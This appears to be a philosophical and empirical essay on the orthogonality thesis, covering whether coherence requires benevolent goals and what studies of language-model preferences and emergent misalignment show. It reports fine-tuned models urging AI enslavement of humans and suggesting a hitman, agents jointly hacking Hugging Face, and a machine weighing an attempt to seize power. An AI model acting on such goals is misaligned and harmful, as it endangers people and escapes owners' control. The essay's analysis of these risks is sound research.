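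In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revisits his earlier view that intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, are open to criticism if they aren't suitably general or don't belong to a coherent and unified set. He recognized that these requirements weren't enough, because people can meet them and still want very different things. A paperclip maximizer meets them better than most people do, because its single desire covers all paperclips and has no other desire to conflict with.

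Smith therefore added that desires must not be arbitrary. He took this to mean that every possible being whose beliefs and desires survived criticism would share these desires. Agreement among actual people would not be enough, because even if they all happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident. He expected moral argument to produce the convergence, because people's opinions change as they reason about what is desirable, and a coherent person's desires follow their opinions.

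Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith gives no adequate reason to expect convergence, or to think that claims about reasons depend on it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman offered the example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to spare his victims. Smith had suggested that people who hold out against moral argument may be intellectually arrogant. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* defends Harman's example against Smith's response and points out that Smith needs unanimity, which a single rational holdout would defeat.

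Smith now thinks the argument failed, and calls his old approach "a dead end". His own example shows why. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon (thinly disguised versions of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon), who each consider the other's premises and reject them on grounds they find satisfactory. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon arrives at a morality of duties based on a kind of contract. To say which of them reasoned badly, we would need to know which premises deserved belief, and Smith can't tell us that without assuming an answer to the question the reasoning was supposed to settle.

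Smith's new route begins with what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A parasite is good of its kind if it feeds well off its host, and an agent is good of its kind if it knows what the world is like and satisfies its desires. An ideal agent would still succeed at this if its circumstances were somewhat different. But its desires may change, so that its earlier and later selves get in each other's way, and other agents may interfere. Smith concludes that ideal agents want everyone to have the ability to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability, and live among other agents like themselves. He has since developed this in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025) into two moral principles, one similar to a principle of duty and the other to a principle about good consequences.

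But my safety from interference depends on what *other* agents want. If all my neighbours want to leave me alone, I am just as safe if I don't want to leave them alone, unless they find out and respond. Smith gives the ideal agent this desire by treating its neighbours as part of what makes it ideal. This adds a substantial requirement beyond consistency, and an agent that cared only about its own success could reject it. Even if Smith is right, a paperclip maximizer would only be far from ideal, and his ranking of agents has room for those, since it includes infants, magpies and great white sharks.

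### Does consistency require valuing other people?

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to derive concern for others from the way people make choices. Walden writes in *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018) that constructivists about value think things are valuable because their value follows from the point of view of someone who already values things. Kantian constructivists, such as Korsgaard, disagree with Humean constructivists about whether practical reasoning as such commits everyone to anything in particular.

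Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, says that it does. Calvin Baker sets out her argument in roughly these steps:

1. People need some conception of who they are in order to have reasons to act, or even to live.
2. Most people find it unacceptable to have no such reasons, because human beings reflect on what they do and demand a justification for it.
3. In finding this unacceptable, they endorse their own reflective humanity as a source of reasons, which amounts to valuing it.
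4. Valuing humanity in oneself rationally requires valuing it in other people, and this gives rise to moral obligations.

In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), the philosopher Allan Gibbard responded to Korsgaard with the example of a perfectly coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, and his desires and plans are entirely consistent. His utility function could be the total pain that everyone else feels, which satisfies all four axioms just as a count of paperclips does.

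Caligula might accept the first three steps. He could value his own power to reflect and choose, if only because he needs it to plan his cruelties. But "my power to choose matters" doesn't logically imply "yours matters too". Korsgaard supports the fourth step by arguing that reasons are essentially public. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a purely private language. On her view, if my pain gives me a reason to make it stop, it gives you one too. She may be right, but this is a further thesis about reasons, and Caligula can reject it without contradicting himself.

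A paperclip maximizer could stop at the second step. Yudkowsky's article on Arbital describes a machine that never considers whether its actions are justified. It calculates which action will lead to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact, and it does the same when choosing how to rewrite its own program. Since it doesn't look for justification, it never endorses a part of itself that does. A Kantian could reply that it isn't really an agent, or isn't really rational. Yudkowsky responds to such definitions that if a machine can build structures the size of a solar system, it makes no practical difference whether we call it intelligent or its aims reasonable.

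Korsgaard's last step also suggests what Geraschenko might have meant by symmetry. An agent that understood the world well would see that it is one agent among many and that nothing makes its own interests special. This may rule out favouring oneself, but it doesn't rule out treating everybody badly. The paperclip maximizer never assumed that its interests were special, and it would melt itself down for wire if that led to more paperclips. A Caligula who wanted everyone to suffer, himself included, would be equally impartial.

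### Indifference to future Tuesdays

It seems much easier to show that Parfit's hedonist is irrational than that Caligula is, since the hedonist's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays harms only him and looks plainly foolish. If even he turns out to be rational, there is little hope of showing that Caligula isn't. Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist, defended the hedonist in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), and Chappell replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). They disagree partly about what the hedonist is like.

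In one version of the story, he ignores future Tuesdays but minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. His preferences at any moment can satisfy the axioms, but they change in a way that others can exploit. Suppose he is due to have a mild operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays a dollar to have an agonizing one on Tuesday instead, and early on Tuesday he pays another dollar to switch back. He ends up with the operation he started with and is two dollars poorer. A requirement of consistency over time could therefore exclude him. Chappell sets this version aside because the man's earlier and later selves are in such strong conflict.

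In another version, the man is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Street argues that he doesn't seem so irrational when we imagine him in detail. Her character Indy has a psychological cycle, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, that makes him detached from pain every Tuesday, rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Pain doesn't distress him on Tuesdays, so it makes sense for him to schedule it then.

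Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences may just track how the pain feels. For a fair test, Chappell imagines a man whose psychology is the same every day and who cares specifically about whether a pain falls on a Tuesday. He then offers this man a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. The first, on Tuesday, causes intense suffering, with brainwashing if necessary to make the man think it is Wednesday, so that detachment can't help him. The second, on Wednesday, causes moderate suffering.

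If Indy is truly indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, he will choose the first session, but then he no longer seems reasonable. If he chooses the second, he wasn't really indifferent. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays is intuitively as irrational as ever.

Chappell seems right that Indy is the wrong example, but the man in the fair test is coherent. His utility function could be minus the total pain he feels on days other than Tuesday, which gives every possible life a number. To call him irrational, Chappell has to judge that the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. That puts a requirement on the content of his preferences, of the kind Broome wanted and a moderate Humean can't accept.

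Someone might prefer a rule against arbitrary exceptions, similar to Smith's demand that desires be general. This would exclude the hedonist, who cares about pain on only six days out of seven, but not an agent that always wants paperclips.

### From irrational to impossible

If Korsgaard and Chappell are both right about what is rational, Caligula and the hedonist are irrational, but it doesn't follow that they couldn't exist or would be bad at planning. Häggström lists three further claims needed to reach that conclusion: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and learning it compels the agent to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it.

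Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could discover that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but it would probably respond that it cares about Go and not about the Ten Commandments. The discovery would change its behaviour only if knowing what is right were enough to motivate any agent. Yudkowsky grants on Arbital that this view of motivation contradicts the orthogonality thesis, and he counts the explicit agent designs as evidence against it, since those agents pursue whatever goal they are given no matter what they learn.

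Gibbard and Street stipulate that their eccentrics are ideally coherent. That is enough for a debate about whether coherence implies morality, because a consistent description of Caligula is a counterexample. But to defend the orthogonality thesis with these characters, we would also need evidence that a mind with Caligula's goals could be as capable as any other. That evidence would have to be about how minds work, such as a design that stays efficient when given his utility function.

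### Restrictions that would not favour kindness

Christiano is more open than Yudkowsky to the orthogonality thesis being false, but he expects most of the plausible ways it could fail to be bad news. People who doubt the thesis often hope instead that intelligence will exclude cruel or pointless goals. Arbital reports that Christiano sees a significant probability, though it isn't his leading hypothesis, that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful machine that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them.

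Goals about the outside world might also be excluded, because a machine may have to keep retraining its own parts as it improves, and it may be able to supervise them properly only if its goal is a direct function of its sensory data. A goal such as "keep this reward signal high" would then survive, while goals about the outside world would drift. This would exclude both of the agents Yudkowsky named to Geraschenko, the friendly agent and the maximizer of actual paperclips.

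In comments under the article, Christiano suggests other mechanisms. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves but bad at serving the agent's goal, and it would have to work constantly to suppress them. An agent that only wants to expand its influence could stop suppressing them and let its character change under competitive pressure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly ties evolved intelligence to survival. If something like this held for machines, it would favour goals that help the machine survive, whether or not they were good for anyone else.

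Christiano also suspects that complicated goals take more resources to pursue. Suppose that a system can't direct its medium-sized decisions toward a goal unless those decisions reflect something about the goal. If it devotes only a billionth of its storage to information about its goal, much of its small-scale activity can't reflect that goal. A goal that takes more information to describe would then be at a disadvantage. The system could save space by storing a pointer, such as "whatever is written in that envelope", but even the pointer might take up more room than the simplest goals. Christiano thinks "human values" are much more likely than "paperclips" to fail in some such way.

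Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how large an efficiency gap the thesis allows between agents with different goals. Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, on which the gap shrinks toward zero as agents become more sophisticated, and he wanted it to hold for any goal, not just making paperclips. He thought Yudkowsky's 99 percent confidence was much too high even if the thesis required only 50 percent efficiency, though he would call that weaker version very likely.

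A small handicap might not matter much. Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world, whose productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project that is 5 percent less productive on average would still win about 48 percent of the time. He adds that the disadvantage would grow if luck averaged out over a long race or if there were more competitors. He calls such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. His mechanisms are speculative, as he acknowledges, and he puts more weight on the general point that nobody understands these systems well enough to be so confident.

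Häggström pictures a goal that changes until it settles. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere, while under the Moral Realism Tall Order it could settle only on the goal that true morality prescribes. His picture also covers the possibilities that goals can settle only at some limited set of points, or that they never settle.

Even a single resting point might not be good for people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if true morality required us to maximize pleasure. A machine that followed this morality would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are surely not the best arrangement for this, so the machine would replace us.

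If only a limited set of goals is stable under reflection, designers could no longer give a machine any goal they liked. They would have to find out which stable goals are acceptable and give the machine a starting goal close enough to one of them that reflection would lead it there. If Christiano's fear is correct, none of the goals a machine could settle on would be friendly, so it could start with a friendly goal and lose it.

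## Do the arguments about AI risk need any of the excluded goals?

Yudkowsky told Geraschenko that every argument he knew of that depends on orthogonality survives without agents that have circular preferences, but he didn't go through the arguments. Writers on AI risk mainly use the thesis to support four claims:

- A friendly AI is possible.
- A harmful AI is possible.
- Intelligence alone won't correct a bad goal.
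- Agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, such as money and computing power.

None of these claims needs an incoherent goal, and the last two are easier to defend if incoherent goals are excluded. The claim about friendly AI also holds, but the coherence requirement rules out some candidate goals that safety researchers care about.

### The four claims with coherent goals only

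A harmful AI is possible only if at least one harmful goal has a utility function, and maximizing the number of paperclips is such a goal. The same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, as Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI Safety*, and neither goal is inconsistent.

A stricter standard of coherence, one that requires bounded utility, affects how reckless a harmful agent would be. A machine that scores n paperclips at n/(n + 1,000,000) won't trade a sure million for a less-than-even chance of any larger number. If its owners guarantee it a million for behaving, and a failed attempt to seize power would leave it with none, it will try only if it thinks its chance of success is better than even. A machine that simply counted paperclips would try with a one-in-a-million chance, as long as success meant more than a trillion paperclips. But a bound doesn't guarantee caution.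 If we replace the million in the formula with 10^30, the guaranteed paperclips score almost nothing, and the machine will risk them for a tiny chance of a vast number.

A friendly AI also needs only one suitable utility function, but some proposed friendly designs don't satisfy all four axioms. The robot that puts obeying a shutdown order above any amount of other work violates continuity. A robot that leaves gaps in its ranking wherever its owner's ranking has them violates completeness. To satisfy both axioms, designers have to replace absolute priorities with large finite weights and fill the gaps with invented exchange rates. They can probably still build something that deserves to be called friendly, so the claim still holds. However, the full set of axioms restricts friendly designs more than it restricts the paperclip maximizer, whose goal involves no gaps or absolute priorities.

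The claim that intelligence won't correct a bad goal is about what happens as an agent learns. A coherent paperclip maximizer that learns more will change its estimates of how many paperclips each plan produces, but it won't find a conflict in its preferences that gives it a reason to revise them. An agent with circular preferences might notice the circle and repair it. If the circle has three options and one is a world of flourishing people, one of the smallest repairs ranks that world first. Incoherent agents are therefore better examples than coherent ones for someone who hopes that greater intelligence will make machines kind, so excluding them makes the claim about bad goals easier to defend.

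The claim about common means benefits even more. An agent that gains money can usually still do everything it could do before, plus some new things. If it has a utility function, its best option now scores at least as high as its best option before, so the extra money can't hurt it, provided the money was free and nobody reacts to its wealth. This is true whether the agent wants paperclips or happy lives. An agent with circular preferences, however, may have no best option. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it can afford only A and B, it takes A. If more money lets it afford C as well, it will prefer another option to whichever one it picks, so it is hard to say that the money has helped.

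However, this claim requires the agent to care about how the world turns out as well as being coherent, and no coherence axiom implies that it does. Money is no use to the agent that wants a number of apples to be both even and odd, or to Shah's robot, whose utility function rewards whatever it does anyway.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises an objection that would affect coherent agents in particular. A real decision involves so many interacting variables that no physical computer could score every possible result. The paper concludes that any realistic utility function is uncomputable, and that arguments about what its maximizer would want therefore don't apply to real machines. But an agent can work out that more steel means more paperclips without scoring every possible future. Similarly, a chess program can rate being a queen up as an advantage without searching the whole game.

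The paper also argues that language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drive to survive or dominate. That may be true, but a goal that comes from outside the model can still do harm. In Levine's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, and no human had given them that goal.

### Would more coherent agents be more dangerous?

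Shah points out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Katja Grace thinks coherence can still affect how an agent behaves, because it can make some behaviours much more likely than others even if it rules none of them out.

Grace's argument depends on separating an agent's preferences from its behaviour. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is enjoying sitting there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. Similarly, a creature that twitches on the ground might have wanted exactly those twitches, or it might have conflicting preferences that it would resolve if it could. Resolving them could change its behaviour, even though an observer could have described the old behaviour as coherent.

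In a more realistic example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Perhaps the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it just wanted its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighed these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards. In that case, both the program and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and the program might also lose out to more consistent ones.

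Grace expects that an agent which becomes coherent will usually end up with goals close to those it started with. For example, an agent might be indifferent about buying or selling a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. It might then buy one for 15 and sell it for 10, and if it started with 100 blue balls, it could lose them all in 20 rounds. It would most naturally fix this by settling on a single price, such as 12. It is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin, although that would be just as coherent. After the fix, the agent wants nearly the same things as before and wastes less in getting them. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives who evaluate everything differently, so it tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next.

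If she is right, restricting the orthogonality thesis to coherent goals excludes agents that undermine their own efforts and keeps the effective ones. The arguments about risk are no less worrying as a result, because a machine with a harmful goal does more harm if it stops wasting effort. A friendly machine would also do more good, so coherence increases an agent's effect on the world without determining whether that effect is good or bad.

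Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and she notes that it hasn't stopped humans from making inconsistent choices in the Allais case. The pressure also doesn't apply to every odd preference. An agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is consistent, though its owner may want to fix it after it gives up too many blue balls on a Tuesday. AI Impacts adds that an agent that loses money through circular preferences might wrongly conclude that losing money is good, because it approved of every trade.

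An agent could also become coherent in a harmless way. It might end up wanting only to twitch, or always to choose whichever option is labelled "A", or it might become indifferent to everything. Grace agrees that people could build such agents deliberately, but she thinks few agents would become like this by making their preferences coherent. An AI system that has preferences at all probably starts out caring about ordinary things like money, points or clicks, and will end up pursuing the same things more shrewdly.

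This is plausible for the red balls, where every repair lies between 10 and 15. It is less clear for circular preferences, where the smallest repairs put different options first. An agent might prefer making paperclips to sitting idle, sitting idle to making staples, and making staples to making paperclips. Equally small repairs could turn it into a paperclip maximizer, a staple maximizer or a machine that prefers to do nothing. So Grace's argument works best for agents whose preferences already roughly agree with each other, and we can learn little from it about agents whose preferences deeply conflict.

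### What an experiment could show

Grace's argument and any forecast of what AI companies will build are both about which agents are likely. Coherence doesn't settle that question. Andrews (2026) makes this point in *Revealed Rationality* about theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. He proposes using the theorems' axioms to test and train AI models, because a developer can check whether a model's choices are consistent without deciding which choices are right. For the same reason, a model could pass every test while pursuing a terrible objective.

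Experiments on today's models can support the thesis more easily than they can refute it. One highly intelligent machine with a pointless or cruel final goal would prove that this combination is possible. Finding only kind ones, however many, wouldn't rule it out, because similar training might have made them all kind. To threaten the thesis, an experiment would have to show that some goals get harder to combine with intelligence even when people try hard to combine them. None of the studies below tests for this. They address whether models have anything like a coherent goal and how easily training changes what they do.

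### Do language models have consistent preferences?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models saw two outcomes at a time and had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first, then fitted a utility function to the answers.

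Their method allows for some randomness by treating each outcome's utility as an average plus noise. If the averages of two outcomes differ by 1, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 percent of the time. The more closely the model's answers fit these predictions, the more they look like those of an agent with a single ranking.

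The fit improved as models got larger. For the largest models, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a circle was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for random answers. Larger models also ranked gambles more closely in line with their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

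Some of the results bear directly on the claims about risk. In 20 short scenarios, larger models were more consistent in ranking intermediate states by how much they valued the likely outcomes, as an agent that values means for the sake of ends would. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed. But they tended to give low rankings to outcomes in which they had coercive power.

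GPT-4o's preferences were consistent, but its answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own well-being was worth more than a middle-class American's. Probably nobody at OpenAI intended this. If the answers reflect values at all, they fit the idea that values can be consistent without being good.

Later studies give several reasons for doubt. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is easy, but predicting new choices is harder. They rewrote statements from the earlier list in seven versions each, from least to most desirable, and kept 100 of these "ladders" after checking that another model agreed with the order. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers the better of two versions should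 choose it over the same unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses the worse one.

Across 16 model configurations, a ladder's results against a given rival held steady or rose with each new version in only 59.5 percent of cases. The best configuration, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, reached 80.1 percent, though it may have helped that Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time. A model can therefore prefer A to B and an improved A to A, but also prefer B to the improved A, so that its preferences form a circle.

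Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. With reasoning off, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 percent, from smallest to largest. Turning reasoning on raised all three scores. The smallest model then scored 58.2 percent, higher than the largest did without reasoning.

The test is very strict, because a ladder fails if a better version wins just one fewer of its 20 contests than the version below it. On average, a smooth rising curve still fitted the results well. The two studies also compared different kinds of pairs. Most pairs drawn from 500 assorted outcomes are far apart in value, so a little noise rarely makes the preferences circular, while neighbouring rungs of a ladder are close in value. Large models therefore seem to have only a rough ranking of outcomes.

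The ranking also depends on what the model is doing when someone asks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million choices from five models, either with no context or while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. With a change of that size, a model that treats 10 lives in one region as equal to one in another could treat 4 or 25 as equal to one when writing something else.

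If we count a choice made in a news article as a different outcome from the same choice in a school essay, the model may still be coherent. But then we can't use its choices in one setting to predict its choices in another, and making such predictions is the main reason for wanting to know its utility function.

For an argument about AI risk, the most important question is whether these rankings affect how models act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that each model's choices fitted a ranking, which predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.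 Other models judged the entries without knowing how the outcome had been ranked.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance given the margin of error. When prompted to make a special effort, the models produced entries that won 76.8 percent of the time, so they had room to improve. Entries written for a clearly harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no cause attached, so consequences had some effect. But that may reflect training to avoid certain topics more than a preference for particular outcomes.

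The models may not have believed in the sponsor. The result still matters for the orthogonality thesis, which is about final goals. A model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked, but doesn't work harder for the ones it ranks highest, hasn't been shown to have a final goal. GPT-4o's strange exchange rate between lives is therefore only weak evidence that a capable machine can pursue a strange goal.

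Economists have a stricter way to study choices, without asking people what they prefer. Suppose a shopper buys four apples when four pears would have cost the same. Prices then change, and the shopper buys four pears although four apples would now be cheaper. No utility function that always values having more fruit fits both purchases. Andrews reviews a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, sharing and food. On average, shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3 percent when comparing purchases would have removed every contradiction. People in similar experiments were less consistent. But the study used relatively few budgets and only two goods per decision, which limited the opportunities for contradiction. In 2026, Tak and colleagues tested language models more directly, by checking them against the four axioms themselves. They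 found widespread violations, though fewer when the models did more reasoning.

These studies all concern the model's own choices. A friendly machine would also need to judge what other people prefer, and consistency is a problem there too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for different items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates weren't consistent in this way, and no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. An assistant could coherently maximize a utility function fitted to such estimates and still misrepresent what its owner wants.

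### Are failures systematic or erratic?

Arguments about AI risk are often about a machine that consistently pursues the wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail this way or fail inconsistently. They divided errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts.

Suppose two thermostats are each meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. The first always settles at 22, so its average squared error is 4, all of it from bias. The second settles at 18 half the time and at 22 the other half. Its average squared error is also 4, but its average temperature is right, so all the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first thermostat and 1 for the second.

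The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each question or task. These covered science and general knowledge, programming, and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder problems take longer, but the pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same problem, even though these had similar success rates.

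Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. On easy questions their errors became more systematic, while on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

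Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. That would weaken some forecasts of AI risk, but it doesn't show that capable agents have goals that violate the four axioms. A trader that swapped fruit in the same circle every day would have an error-incoherence of 0, because its mistakes never vary. A paperclip maximizer that was bad at engineering might score close to 1, because its factories would fail differently each time.

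Averaging ten independent answers also cuts variance to a tenth, though an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again. The tasks in the study mostly had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train models towards a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias will remain after other errors disappear in more capable models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked towards a common goal, so evidently not all failures are erratic.

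### How easily does training change a model's behaviour?

If developers could train a model to have any goal they liked, that would be strong practical support for the orthogonality thesis. The closest thing to a test so far happened by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

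The effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment, didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for the same flawed code, for instance to teach a class about security. They suggest that the model detects the apparent intention behind the answers.

Researchers still dispute how common it is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley's team chose the original eight questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate was only 6 percent on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, where the effect appeared again, and on 12 open models, using 240 prompts. They trained each model twice, with different random starting conditions. Only two of the 12 became misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that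 make up a model).

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear connection with size. The two results may be compatible. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, which is below the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found the consistent effect. And when Domingues and colleagues trained the models on insecure code and asked the original eight questions, they too found no misaligned answers, although the models had become more discriminatory on other tests. Most of the large changes came from other kinds of training data.

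The researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early can prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping at the right moment avoided the misalignment and kept 93 percent of the new skill on average. Betley and colleagues concluded that the two changes were too closely connected for early stopping to work, but they had tracked a different model, which may explain the disagreement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment is more fragile than earlier work implied, and that models can switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changes. It suggests that superficial features of the data may explain part of the effect.

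The ability scores are the most interesting figures for the orthogonality thesis. Domingues and colleagues measured how much each kind of bad behaviour increased as a fraction of the largest possible increase. A model that misbehaved 10 percent of the time before training and 37 percent after would score 0.3. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 on average, while its results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions fell by only 1.7 percentage points, though the share of its answers that made sense fell by about 11 points. Ministral-3-14B changed most, at 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points of ability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may have been incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B scored lowest, at 0.001, possibly because the training method couldn't reach much of its unusual architecture.

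So at least one fairly capable model started behaving much worse while losing very little of its measured ability, as we would expect if ability and values can vary separately. But bad behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a bad goal. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and a model that recommends a hitman to one user and praises Nazis to another isn't obviously trying to achieve anything. If Grace is right, pressure towards coherence could turn these scattered tendencies into a more definite aim, but none of these experiments trained a misaligned model further to see whether that happens.
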